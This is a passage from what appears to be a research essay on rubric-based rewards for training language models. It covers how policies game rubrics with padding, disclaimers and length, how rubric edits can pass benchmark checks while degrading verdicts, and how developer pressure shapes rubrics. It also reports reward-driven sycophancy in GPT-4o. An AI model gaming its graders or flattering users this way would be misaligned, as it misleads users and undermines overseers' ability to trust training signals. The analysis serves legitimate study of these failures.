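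Some developers use a model to write shared criteria, which combines both kinds of concentration. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to translate Anthropic's constitution, a document on how its Claude models should behave, into rubric items. The researchers then checked the items for gaps, overlaps and ambiguous scoring rules, and ended up with 329. The constitution supplied the principles, but the model drafted each item's definition, scoring scale and grading guidance.

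*Thomson* (2026) describes guidelines for how a model should respond on contested issues for more than 100 countries. Its developers collected the issues with experts, generated the guidelines automatically, and reviewed only some of them by hand. Their software can produce unlimited training queries from the issues and guidelines, so one guideline can govern any number of responses. Outsiders could therefore have a large stake in what the guidelines say. For example, a government that cares how a model describes a disputed border would have a strong reason to try to influence the relevant guideline.

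### Changing a rubric and exploiting it

Pressure on the rubric author and a policy's exploitation of the rubric can both raise the reward without improving the answers, but pressure on the author works by changing the rubric's text. Someone might persuade the author to raise the weight of a friendly closing remark from 1 to 3 in the rubric for the question about the capital of France. A policy exploiting the unchanged rubric might instead start ending every answer with a friendly remark because the rubric already gives a point for it. Comparing the rubric before and after training shows whether its text changed, but not who or what caused the change.

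A better criterion can stop a particular form of exploitation, but if someone is influencing the rubric author, that person can influence the new criterion too.

When an independent author writes a static rubric, the policy cannot influence the rubric during the run. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) represents a decision problem as a causal diagram and proves that a system can have an incentive to control a variable only if a causal path runs from its decision through that variable to its reward. Here the decision is the policy's response, which affects the grader's verdicts and, through them, the reward. The static rubric also affects the verdicts, but the response does not affect the rubric, so the policy can have no incentive to control the rubric's text.

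Everitt and colleagues illustrate the principle with a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Such a system can have an incentive to change users' opinions, because their opinions affect which posts they click on. Rewarding it instead for clicks predicted by a fixed model of the original users removes this incentive, since changing the real users no longer affects the reward. The system still has an incentive to raise the predicted clicks, just as a policy with a static rubric still has an incentive to obtain favorable verdicts.

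A policy can therefore gain a lot of reward by exploiting a static rubric. Wang, Du and colleagues measured true quality with two stronger reward models and found that 41% to 66% of the policies' gain in reward had no matching gain in quality. To find the source of the excess, they examined 228 pairs of responses to the same prompt that were about equally good but received very different scores. The higher-scoring responses tended to have more formatting, bulleted key points, closing summaries, lists of outside resources and disclaimers. Self-praise was rare, and no response contained text addressed to the grader.

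Even if the text stays fixed, what it tests in practice can change, which Shan and Shao call semantic drift. "Factual accuracy", for example, is a different test for a policy that makes obvious mistakes than for one whose rare errors are hard to find. Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable systems will put resources into producing outputs that are harder to evaluate. They have only a partial argument for this, unlike their results about gaming a fixed evaluation, which they prove. In either case, the criteria apply less reliably even though nobody has rewritten them.

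### A policy does not lobby

The employees in Milgrom and Roberts's account know that a decision is coming, work out what they stand to gain, and take time from their jobs to influence it. A policy in training need not do any of this, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scored well. Wang and Huang defend the comparison with a standard argument in economics, that modeling a system as an optimizer is useful if it behaves like one, whatever happens inside it. The defense works well for exploitation, because a response that exploits the rubric receives a reward at once.

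It works less well for upstream influence. Suppose a rubric author reads the policy's responses every 100 steps and revises the criteria. At step 50, the policy produces a response that later persuades the author to drop a difficult criterion. That response earns no extra reward for this, because it was scored under the old rubric. Later responses benefit, whether or not they resemble it. Responses therefore affect the rubric, and the rubric affects later rewards, which is the causal path that Everitt and colleagues require. But their criterion establishes only that an incentive is possible, not how strong it is or whether a particular training algorithm would lead the policy to follow it.

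*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that adding a second level of selection can change what a program learns, even when the measure of performance stays the same. In one test, a simple program had to predict two random numbers, and its best prediction for both was always zero. A prediction above 0.5 for one of them increased the current error but made the other number easier to predict on the next step. Under ordinary training, programs did not learn to exploit this. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike then trained several programs in parallel and periodically replaced the worst-performing 20% with copies from the best-performing 20%. With this second level of selection, programs often learned to make the worse prediction for the sake of the later gain.

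Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when a learner behaves as if it were absent, and revealed when the learner would learn to act on it with enough training. A similar outer loop could arise in AI development if a company trains several versions of a policy, lets each version's responses shape the rubric used to score it, and keeps the highest-scoring version. This selection would favor versions whose responses led to easier rubrics. Krueger and colleagues' experiments used small artificial environments without rubrics, so they establish a mechanism but not how often it operates in practice.

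The condition $p \times S > c$ therefore applies to people and companies, who can compare the value of an attempt with its cost. Pressure from a policy in training depends instead on whether its responses can affect the rubric and whether training or selection favors the responses that do.

The losses also differ. Lobbying takes time from an employee's job, whereas training that raises only a policy's score uses computing power that might have improved its answers. Wang, Du and colleagues found that quality mostly stopped improving rather than collapsing, and ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. They attribute this to a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point.

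### Four routes to the rubric's text

Pressure on rubric authors comes most directly from people with a stake in the result. A developer may want a model that scores well on a benchmark, an expert may prefer the methods of a particular profession, and a customer or government may want certain answers. The economic argument applies to them with little change. Shan and Shao warn that people come to treat a written rubric as an objective standard, which can hide whose values dominate. This route would be less plausible if rubric authors with opposing interests, given the same prompts, wrote rubrics that ranked responses the same way, or if drafts did not move toward the wishes of interested parties after their authors had contact with them.

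Influence can also arise without any pressure when the rubric author is a model with the same tendencies as the policy. If both learned from similar data, the author may treat a bulleted summary as a mark of quality, and the policy may already produce one. Milgrom and Roberts would probably class this with favoritism toward a protégé, not with influence costs. A developer could address it by choosing a different author. To test for it, researchers could compare rubrics from related and unrelated authors of equal ability. If the policy's reward exceeded its independently measured quality by the same amount under both, shared tendencies would not explain the excess. Wang, Du and colleagues found that reward models from the policy's own family scored its responses about 0.1 standard deviations higher, but that training did not exploit them any more than unrelated ones. A related model might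 still make different mistakes when choosing criteria than when scoring.

The policy can influence the rubric author more directly when the author sees the policy's responses. In *AMARIS* (2026), the author model may add criteria in response to new behavior, delete those it considers obsolete or harmful, and change the criteria's weights, but it may not alter a core set meant to keep the policy from drifting too far. *MetaRubric* (2026), by contrast, forbids a model that revises its multiple-choice questions from inspecting responses from the models under evaluation. This resembles Powell's closed door and has the same drawback, because an author who never sees the responses cannot correct a criterion that the policy has learned to exploit. The influence is most direct when the policy writes its own rubric. Shan and Shao warn of feedback loops when a rubric and a policy change together.

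A good author would tighten a criterion after finding a loophole, so a revision made in response to the policy does not by itself show harmful influence. There would be evidence against such influence if revisions made after reading the policy's responses agreed with independent experts as closely as revisions made without reading them, and gave the policy no unearned advantage. If a policy writes its own rubrics, researchers could save a copy before training and have the saved and trained versions write criteria for the same prompts. If both sets of criteria produced similar scores on a fixed collection of responses, training would not have shifted the criteria in the policy's favor.

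A model may write rubrics for its successor, which then writes rubrics for the next model. Even if each rubric stays fixed during its own training run, a preference can pass from author to policy and grow over several generations. If developers also choose authors by how well their successors score, they create the kind of outer loop that Krueger and colleagues studied, and they may keep an author because its rubrics are easy to satisfy. Developers could test whether the rubrics pass on the preference by having an unrelated model write them for one generation. If the preference kept growing at the same rate, something other than the rubrics was probably passing it on.

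## How much the rubric's text decides

Nobody gains from influencing a rubric author unless the rubric's text changes what training rewards. If graders reached the same verdicts whatever a criterion said, the stakes $S$ in the condition $p \times S > c$ would be close to zero. In 2026, several research groups measured how much the text matters, mostly by keeping the models fixed and changing the rubric or how its criteria count toward the score.

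### Grader errors and rubric errors

A policy's reward can rise without better answers when the grader credits criteria that the responses don't meet, which a better grader would fix. It can also rise when the grader applies the rubric correctly but the rubric leaves out something important, which is the fault of the rubric's author. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates these two causes. Researchers at Scale AI trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a public collection of machine-written rubrics. In each domain, one run used the weak grader GPT-4o-mini and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same.

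A panel of three models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then applied the same rubrics to the same responses. The panel was not used in training. On the untrained model's responses, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of science verdicts, and the strong grader agreed on 92.1% in both domains. The panel can make mistakes, but in a comparison with about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels from experts in each domain, its members agreed with the experts about as well as experts usually agree with one another.

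Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the policy had just started to receive credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

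The weak grader gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. In 36% of the cases, a criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In most of the other cases, the grader credited a claim that the response only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. Even these errors depend partly on the rubric's author, who can split a criterion with several parts into separate ones.

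### The same judges with and without the rubric

The researchers had a panel of three models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong grader against the original model's answers on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them. Both methods produced a majority winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of those the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it.

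When the panel rated without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's overall rating fell from 4.91 to 3.89. Its average for completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, relevance from 5.91 to 4.82, and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80.

The researchers' name for the second kind of judging, "rubric-free", is not quite accurate. Its prompt lists five qualities to rate and instructs the judges to count false claims and to rank a shorter, fully accurate answer above a long list with several errors. The experiment therefore compares two texts, one by RubricHub's authors and one by the researchers. It is strong evidence that instructions can reverse the verdicts of capable models, but weaker evidence that the trained model became worse, because that conclusion depends on accepting the researchers' standards. Most people who ask a medical question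 would probably accept them.

The reversal was less common with physician-written rubrics. On HealthBench, the medical benchmark, the trained model won when judged with the rubric but lost when judged without it on 33% of the prompts where both judgments were clear, compared with 70% for the RubricHub rubrics. Its overall rating without a rubric fell by only 0.24 points.

### Rubrics that pay for content

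The researchers suspect that the RubricHub rubrics favored the trained model because 90.2% of their weight is on criteria that reward including content. They calculated this after a language model sorted the 12,956 criteria by type. Criteria that require a specific statement carry 49.4% of the weight, and those that require a list of items carry another 17.9%. Only 3.6% is on criteria that require the grader to check whether the answer is correct, and 5.0% is on criteria that forbid something. The imbalance is understandable, because an author can list the facts that a good answer contains but not every way an answer might mislead.

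Training had the largest effect on criteria that ask for a safety disclaimer, of which the policy met 25.6% before training and 60.4% afterwards. Its average response also grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. When the researchers followed the same prompts through training, meeting more of the content criteria correlated with longer responses (0.53), more factual claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but not with a higher share of incorrect claims (−0.01). The policy apparently made more mistakes because it made more claims.

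The researchers describe this link as correlational because they never varied the balance of criteria. Many things change together during training, and they ran each configuration only once. A direct test would train policies on rubrics that differ only in how much weight they give errors. The HealthBench result fits the explanation, since physicians' rubrics put less of their weight (76.1%) on content. But those rubrics also had different authors and covered different prompts.

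### When easy criteria make up for a critical one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes this explanation and attributes much of the problem to the plain sum, which lets a response make up for missing a critical criterion with points from others. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and graded it with two sets of HealthBench criteria, both from physicians. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. It fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a smaller set of consensus criteria, which test whether the response makes the right decision for the user. The same grader applied both sets, so the opposite results come from the content of the criteria.

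In response to one test prompt, "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters. The answer failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in verbose text.

The reward favored such answers even before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming an item from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and recommending a needless high-risk test made almost no difference. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as an ordinary paraphrase changed it. An answer could therefore omit its main recommendation and still score higher if it mentioned a medical term from the rubric.

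The proposed remedy is to make the credit for each group of criteria all-or-nothing. Suppose the response meets each criterion independently, and let $p_j$ be the probability that it meets criterion $j$. If criterion $i$ belongs to group $k$, the expected reward $\mathbb{E}[R]$ changes with $p_i$ as follows:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i}=\frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell}\prod_{j\neq i} p_j$$

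Here $W_k$ is the group's total weight, and the product covers the other criteria in the group. In a plain sum, meeting an easy criterion adds the same amount whatever else the response does. In a group with three other criteria, each met half the time, meeting the easy one adds on average only an eighth of the group's weight. It adds nothing if the response always fails one of the others.

In the sodium bicarbonate rubric described earlier, regrouping the criteria changes the reward even though the criteria and verdicts stay the same. The response that recommended about five times the safe dose earned 9/22, or 0.41, under a plain sum. Suppose the author puts all the criteria that concern the dose, including the warning against overcorrection, in one group worth 18 points, and puts reading the patient's data and interpreting the deficit in a second group worth 5. The response fails the dose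 group and earns 5/23, or 0.22. If the author also moves the criterion for using the patient's data into the dose group, the reward falls to 2/23, or 0.09.

Regrouping raised the trained policy's appropriateness score, which is based on the consensus criteria, from 26.0 to 34.9. Having the grader read the whole list and give one grade raised it to 36.7. Changes that kept the sum had much less effect. A limit that made answers 42% shorter brought the score to 27.1. The score was 25.3 in another run, where the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the weight of formatting and duplicate criteria, and deducted points for needless tests. Changing the weights had almost no effect in this experiment, even though weights are the most obvious way for an author to signal what matters.

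Adding a single criterion had about as much effect as regrouping. When the researchers added one that required the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, appropriateness rose to 34.2 under the plain sum, with no loss on the other set of criteria. The new criterion had between a fifth and half as much weight as all the existing ones combined. The improvement is not surprising, since the criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' consensus criteria, and the researchers do not count it as part of their method. But the result is encouraging for someone who wants a policy to behave in a certain way, because adding one sentence to every rubric, with enough weight, greatly changed the trained model's behavior.

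The two explanations are compatible, because summing verdicts makes easy points valuable and rubrics that mostly reward content offer many easy points. Neither explains everything, since even the best of the regrouped rewards left appropriateness far below the untrained model's 54.1. The pattern also varies by domain. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered little, and the researchers had to rewrite them as well. In the writing domain, training on a plain sum made answers more appropriate. The size of the medical loss also depends on the grader. It was 28.1 points when graded by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose verdicts agree with physicians' nearly as well as physicians' verdicts agree with one another, and 8.2 points when graded by a model from the training grader's family.

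### Edits that pass the benchmark

Developers usually check a revised rubric by testing whether a model that uses it still agrees with trusted labels on a benchmark. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, showed that a rubric can pass this check and still change verdicts elsewhere. In their setup, a model reads a rubric and chooses the better of two responses, so it keeps more discretion than a grader that checks criteria one by one. Let $A_B$ be its agreement with the reference labels on the benchmark and $A_T$ its agreement on a target domain, where developers will use the rubric but have not tested it. Replacing rubric $R$ with $R'$ causes what Ding and colleagues call rubric-induced preference drift if

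$$A_T(R') < A_T(R)-\tau \quad\text{and}\quad A_B(R') \ge A_B(R)-\varepsilon$$

where $\tau$ is the smallest drop that counts as drift and $\varepsilon$ is the small loss on the benchmark that a developer would tolerate.

The researchers tested four pairs of benchmark and target domains, two about helpfulness and two about harmlessness, and chose edits to cause drift. In one helpfulness pair, the edited rubric barely changed agreement on the benchmark, from 72.8% to 73.2%, but lowered it on the target from 61.9% to 52.4%. In one harmlessness pair, agreement rose from 68.6% to 70.6% on the benchmark but fell from 82.6% to 54.7% on the target, a drop of 27.9 points. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the model had little ability left to pick the less harmful response. The same edited rubric also lowered agreement by about 22 points when Gemma-3-27B applied it and by about 19 when DeepSeek-V3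 did, although the researchers had chosen it using a different model.

People reading the rubrics would probably not have noticed the problem. In blind comparisons, human judges and two language models tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals. One edited rubric leaned toward shorter answers, and another treated refusing to engage as the safest response. Both preferences can sound sensible in a rubric but are wrong for many prompts.

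An edit can cause drift without being malicious. Ding and colleagues also tried rewrites made without feedback on performance. These lowered agreement on the targets by 2.1 to 4.7 points, while benchmark scores stayed about the same or rose. Deliberate edits did more damage in every pair, but a developer who saw only a drop of three or four points could not tell whether anyone had intended it.

The drift carried over into trained models. The researchers used the original and edited rubrics to label pairs of responses, trained versions of LLaMA-3-8B on each set of labels, and had a third model compare the results. When trained and tested on the target domain, the edited-rubric version won only 40.2% of comparisons for helpfulness and 41.7% for harmlessness. It also did worse when trained and tested on the benchmark domain, winning 43.1% and 33.7%, even though the two rubrics had agreed with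 the benchmark labels about equally often. Two rubrics can make the same number of mistakes on different pairs, and a policy learns from which responses the labels favor.

Ding and colleagues then tried three safeguards. They gave the judging model a few correctly labeled examples, took a majority vote of three models, or required the edited rubric to also pass a second benchmark. The table shows the remaining drop in agreement on the target domain, in percentage points. Each pair's name lists the source of the benchmark first, then the target.

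| Pair | No safeguard | Labeled examples | Majority vote | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-Real (helpfulness) | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Ultra-Creative (helpfulness) | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| SafeRLHF-RMB (harmlessness) | 27.9 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| Anthropic-SafeRLHF (harmlessness) | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

The second benchmark worked best in three of the pairs but had no effect in the pair with the largest drop. The labeled examples hardly helped. Voting protects against mistakes that models make independently, but here all three models were following the same text.

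These experiments used pairwise choices, and editing a rubric may have a different effect when the score is a weighted sum of separate verdicts on each criterion. Separate verdicts leave the judging model less freedom to reinterpret the whole rubric, but an author can still change what each criterion rewards.

### When the grader does not follow the text

An author's influence also depends on whether the grader uses the criterion. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, grade responses to HealthBench conversations. They then trained a classifier to predict its verdicts from the text of the criterion, without the conversation or the response. The classifier's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts, was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model had written the responses. Guessing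 would give 50%. Ordinary accuracy is less informative because, for one of those models, always predicting the more common verdict would have been right 89.4% of the time, more often than the classifier was.

Some of the link between wording and verdicts is harmless, because most responses will fail a demanding criterion and its wording shows that it is demanding. Criteria that responses failed were longer on average and contained more words about failure. Bagaria and colleagues do not claim that the wording caused the verdicts. Still, if wording predicts verdicts this well, an author can estimate which criteria a policy will easily meet before seeing any of its responses, and could use that knowledge to write either a useful rubric or an easy one.

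Bagaria and colleagues tested whether the grader was following the rubric's text by reversing the meaning of criteria while keeping the responses the same. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so in only 16.8% of cases for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's. In most of the other cases, the grader marked both the criterion and its opposite as not met.

They also kept the criterion fixed and compared a response meant to satisfy it with one meant to violate it. The grader distinguished them correctly in 186 of 493 pairs, reversed them in 88, and gave both the same verdict in the rest. The gain, as Fan and colleagues measure it, is (186 − 88)/493, or about 0.20, well below the average of 0.71 they measured for Mistral-7B. With a gain of 0.20, a criterion has a fifth of the influence its weight suggests. The true figure may be higher, because another small model wrote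 the responses and some may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended.

With a grader like this, rewriting a criterion to mean its opposite would often leave the verdict unchanged. The stronger grader in the Scale AI experiments agreed with the panel on 92.1% of verdicts, so it presumably follows the text much more closely. Replacing a weak grader with a strong one therefore reduces one kind of exploitation but gives the rubric author's wording more influence over the verdicts.

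### What a fixed list can miss

However carefully someone writes a rubric, it will leave something out. A theorem by Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, makes a version of this claim precise. Take any finite set of criteria $c_1,\dots,c_n$, each of which assigns a number to every pair of a prompt and a response. There is then some measure of true quality $Q$ that varies from one response to another but that no weighting of the criteria can predict at all:

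$$\min_{\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n,\,\beta}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(Q-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i c_i-\beta\Big)^2\Big]=\mathrm{Var}(Q)$$

The left side is the smallest average squared error that any choice of weights $\alpha_i$ and constant $\beta$ can achieve. The right side is the error from ignoring the criteria and always guessing the average quality.

The proof treats criteria as directions in a space. A list of $n$ criteria covers at most $n$ independent directions, and if the space has more, some $Q$ is at right angles to all the criteria. For example, suppose four responses are equally likely and the only criterion is that the response recommends seeing a doctor. Responses 1 and 2 meet it, but only responses 1 and 3 are medically correct. Half of the responses that meet the criterion are correct, and so are half of those that don't, so the criterion gives no information about correctness, whatever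 its weight.

The theorem assumes one fixed list for all prompts, a linear combination of scores, and more distinct cases than the list has directions to cover, so it does not apply directly to rubrics written separately for each prompt, like those in RubricHub. It proves only that some missed quality $Q$ exists, and $Q$ could be an arbitrary pattern with no practical meaning. Gupta and colleagues present the result as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, not as a refutation of how well such criteria perform in practice. They conjecture informally that generating new criteria for each prompt would avoid the problem.

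Chen and colleagues later cited the theorem more loosely, writing that Gupta's team showed that fixed rubrics struggle to approximate complex reward functions. Complexity is not part of the theorem, which also does not establish how often a fixed rubric fails on the qualities people want. Evidence for that has to come from experiments such as the medical ones, where the rubrics gave little weight to brevity and accuracy and training made both worse.

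### Leverage without evidence of influence

A rubric author can have a lot of influence. In these experiments, the choice of criteria determined which of two models looked better, adding one criterion changed how a policy behaved, and edits that passed the usual check made verdicts worse in another domain. The author has less influence when the grader ignores the wording, and some of the author's decisions have less effect than others, as the failed attempt at reweighting shows.

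None of this is evidence that anyone has used that leverage for private benefit. Ding and colleagues made the harmful edits themselves, to see whether it could be done. RubricHub may emphasize content only because errors are hard to list in advance, and developers added up verdicts long before anyone studied the consequences. The experiments show that $S$ can be large in the condition $p \times S > c$. They do not measure $p$, the chance that a rubric author gives in, which depends on who the author is and what they want.

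## Developers and hired experts as rubric authors

Employees who set the criteria for their company's models care how the finished model behaves, because the company has to sell it and is responsible for what it does. An expert hired by the hour may never learn which model the criteria will train, and mainly needs a reviewer to accept the work.

### The tuning loop

Developers usually revise a rubric several times. They train a policy on it, read the outputs, change some wording or a weight, and train again. Suppose a company trains a model to answer customers' questions, and the first version is polite but long-winded. Staff add a criterion for brevity. The second version is brief but leaves out warnings, so they increase the weight on warnings, and they continue until they like the answers. Each rubric is fixed during training, but the staff choose which one to keep according to their own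 taste.

Nobody has to intend a bias for this to produce one. Suppose a developer tries $n$ versions of a rubric and keeps the one whose policy does best on the developer's own assessment, $M = Q + B$. Here $Q$ is the quality that users would recognize, and $B$ is whatever the staff overrate, such as answers written in their own style. If $Q$ and $B$ vary independently from version to version, with normal distributions around zero, the average bias of the chosen version is

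$$\mathbb{E}[B\mid\text{chosen}] = m_n\,\frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2+\sigma_B^2}}$$

where $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations and $m_n$ is the average value of the largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. With ten versions, $m_n$ is about 1.54. If both standard deviations are 1, the chosen version has an average bias of 1.09. Its true quality is also 1.09 above average, so the tuning was worthwhile, but the developer sees a gain of 2.18 and half of it is an illusion. With a hundred versions, the bias rises to 1.77.

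Developers edit with a purpose instead of drawing versions at random, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism. The effect should be strongest where the same few people write the criteria and judge the results. Judges with different tastes would make $B$ smaller, because their preferences would partly cancel out.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) described such a loop in detail in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They wanted chat models to refuse dangerous requests without also refusing harmless ones, and they used rules partly to limit raters' discretion. When raters ranked responses to messages about self-harm, some preferred those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other regions. They thought that replacing the raters with a model and a general instruction to prefer the less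 harmful response would still leave the model a lot of discretion.

Mu and colleagues assume that "relevant stakeholders" have already agreed which requests are unsafe and how the model should treat them, and they treat policy design as outside the paper's scope. For their experiments they used a simplified policy on erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, which assigns each kind of request a brief refusal, a sympathetic refusal or full compliance. If a company's departments disagree about what a model should refuse, they would argue about it when designing the policy.

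The researchers then split the policy into short statements that could be true or false of a response, such as "contains an apology" or "criticizes the user." They also decided which combinations of these were ideal and which were unacceptable. A grader model estimated how likely each statement was to be true. To make the grader match their own judgment, the researchers labeled 518 responses and adjusted the grader's instructions by hand. The largest grader they tried agreed with their labels 93.6% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the smallest.

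The total reward adds the rules to an ordinary reward model:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

$R_{\text{helpful}}$ is the score from a model trained on raters' preferences about helpfulness alone. Each $\phi_i$ is the grader's probability for a statement, or for a category such as "ideal", and $w_i$ is its weight. For any two sample responses, an algorithm looked for weights that would make the total score of the one ranked better under the rules at least 1 higher than the other's. Suppose the helpfulness model gives a proper refusal 0.5 and dangerous instructions 2.0. The weighted terms must then add 2.5 more to the refusal's score than to the instructions' score, 1.5 to close the gap and 1 for the margin. The fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The algorithm set the individual weights, but people had decided the ranking it had to reproduce.

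In a side experiment, the researchers set the weights by hand. When they multiplied every weight by ten, the share of forbidden requests refused in the ideal style rose from 2.9% to 67.5%, presumably because the rules now counted for more relative to the helpfulness score.

The researchers could check a reward on sample responses not used in the fitting and revise it before any training. Some problems appeared only after training, such as the poor style of the sympathetic refusals. The researchers improved these refusals by raising the number of prompts that call for them from about a quarter of the number of harmless prompts to roughly the same number. This fix did not change the rules, so someone who cannot edit a rubric may still be able to change its effect by choosing the prompts.

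The rules worked well by the researchers' own measures. In a blind comparison, the model trained with them avoided disallowed content 97.3% of the time and wrongly refused 3.0% of harmless requests. A model trained on raters' safety judgments avoided disallowed content every time but wrongly refused about 15% of harmless requests. The main automated test reused the statements from the reward, as Mu and colleagues acknowledge, but tests with outside tools showed the same trade-off. The judges in the blind comparison were members of the research team who knew the policy very well. They were suited to judging whether a model follows that policy, but their verdicts cannot show whether the policy disallows the right content.

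Developers who rely on raters have to tune their rewards too. The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on the raters' judgments refused every harmless request in the evaluation, because the data contained too few examples of bad refusals. The researchers added refusals from a list of about 50 and trained the model again. Rules are faster to correct, because a better instruction to the grader applies to all the data at once, while new human data can take a long time to collect.

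The paper presents speed as an advantage, and it is one for a company that wants to fix an honest mistake, but speed also lowers $c$, the cost of an attempt to change what the model does. A tuning loop meets none of the three conditions under which Milgrom and Roberts expected influence over rules to stay modest, because staff revise the rules after seeing the results, can roughly predict what each revision will do, and can make it in minutes.

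Reports from 2026 describe both developers and contractors writing criteria. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) found that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and critique possible responses. One of their guides asks for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm", so OpenAI sets the criterion, but contractors decide how much warmth is appropriate. Elsewhere, according to *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026), contractors write rubrics that developers use to train and evaluate models. Strict nondisclosure agreements cover this work, making it hard for outsiders to learn how companies later revise the criteria.

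### Pressure on what models should say

Pressure on an AI company is easier to observe than its effect on a rubric. A company can change how a model behaves by changing the reward or by rewriting the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Many public disputes concern only the system prompt.

At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, management put pressure on the people who produce training data. *Inside Grok's war on woke*, BusinessGhana's version of a Business Insider report, draws on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. It describes how xAI's "tutors" worked to make the chatbot Grok the alternative to "woke" competitors that Musk wanted. Their training document included instructions to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". These instructions probably affected what Grok learned, but they were for data annotators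 and do not show that xAI wrote them into a rubric or computed a reward from them.

xAI's changes to Grok's system prompt received more attention. In July 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported that the company had instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Another instruction told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, recounts, and Grok afterwards posted antisemitic comments. A company can edit a system prompt without any training, so neither change is evidence about rewards. They do indicate that xAI was willing to rewrite written instructions to change how Grok handles political claims.

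OpenAI has put a measure of product success directly into a reward. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. It explained the following month that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Users' ratings were enough to encourage flattery without a rubric or anyone lobbying for it. The contractors in Cox's report now have instructions to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. Several lawsuits allege that GPT-4o's flattery contributed to suicides, which gives OpenAI a legal reason for this criterion, though it is unclear from the instructions whether the lawsuits prompted it.

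Developers also write criteria for political bias. In October 2025, OpenAI published a test in which a model grades responses for several kinds of bias, such as expressing personal political opinions. A month later, Anthropic published one that compares a model's answers to requests from opposing political sides. Both are evaluations, which a company can use to choose between models without including them in a reward. But Anthropic also said that it rewards its Claude models in training for matching written traits, one of which is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal.

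Governments can apply pressure as customers. A US executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directed agencies to buy only language models that follow the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Vendors may be able to meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. The order does not prescribe training rewards, and a vendor could try to comply through the system prompt alone. A company that wants federal contracts has a reason to reward neutrality in training, but the order is not evidence that any company has done so.

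### When a developer uses its own authority

A defender of the developers could reply that most of this is not influence. A company that builds a model, pays for it and is liable for the damage it does is a natural principal, the economists' term for the party on whose behalf others act, and deciding how the model should behave is part of its job. When OpenAI overrides raters who prefer a US hotline number, it takes a decision away from people who had no authority to make it for users elsewhere. The defender could also justify the tuning loop on the grounds that nobody can foresee everything a criterion will do, so a responsible company has to look at the results and revise.

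The reply is largely right by Milgrom and Roberts's definition, because a decision maker who acts on its own judgment is not swaying anyone. If Musk wants Grok to be less "woke" and xAI's tutors carry this out, the company is exercising authority. One may still object to that authority because it gives a single person too much say over what millions of people read. Published principles or public input might partly answer this objection, but ending lobbying inside xAI would not.

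The reply is weaker when it treats a company as one person. Sales staff, safety researchers and product managers want different things from a model, and whoever edits the rubric works alongside all of them. Suppose a product manager's bonus depends on how often people open the app, and the manager engages in an influence activity by spending a week persuading colleagues to give more weight to a warm tone. The manager may be right that users like warmth, in which case the company loses little more than the week. But if warm answers replace corrections that users needed, the company also loses those corrections.

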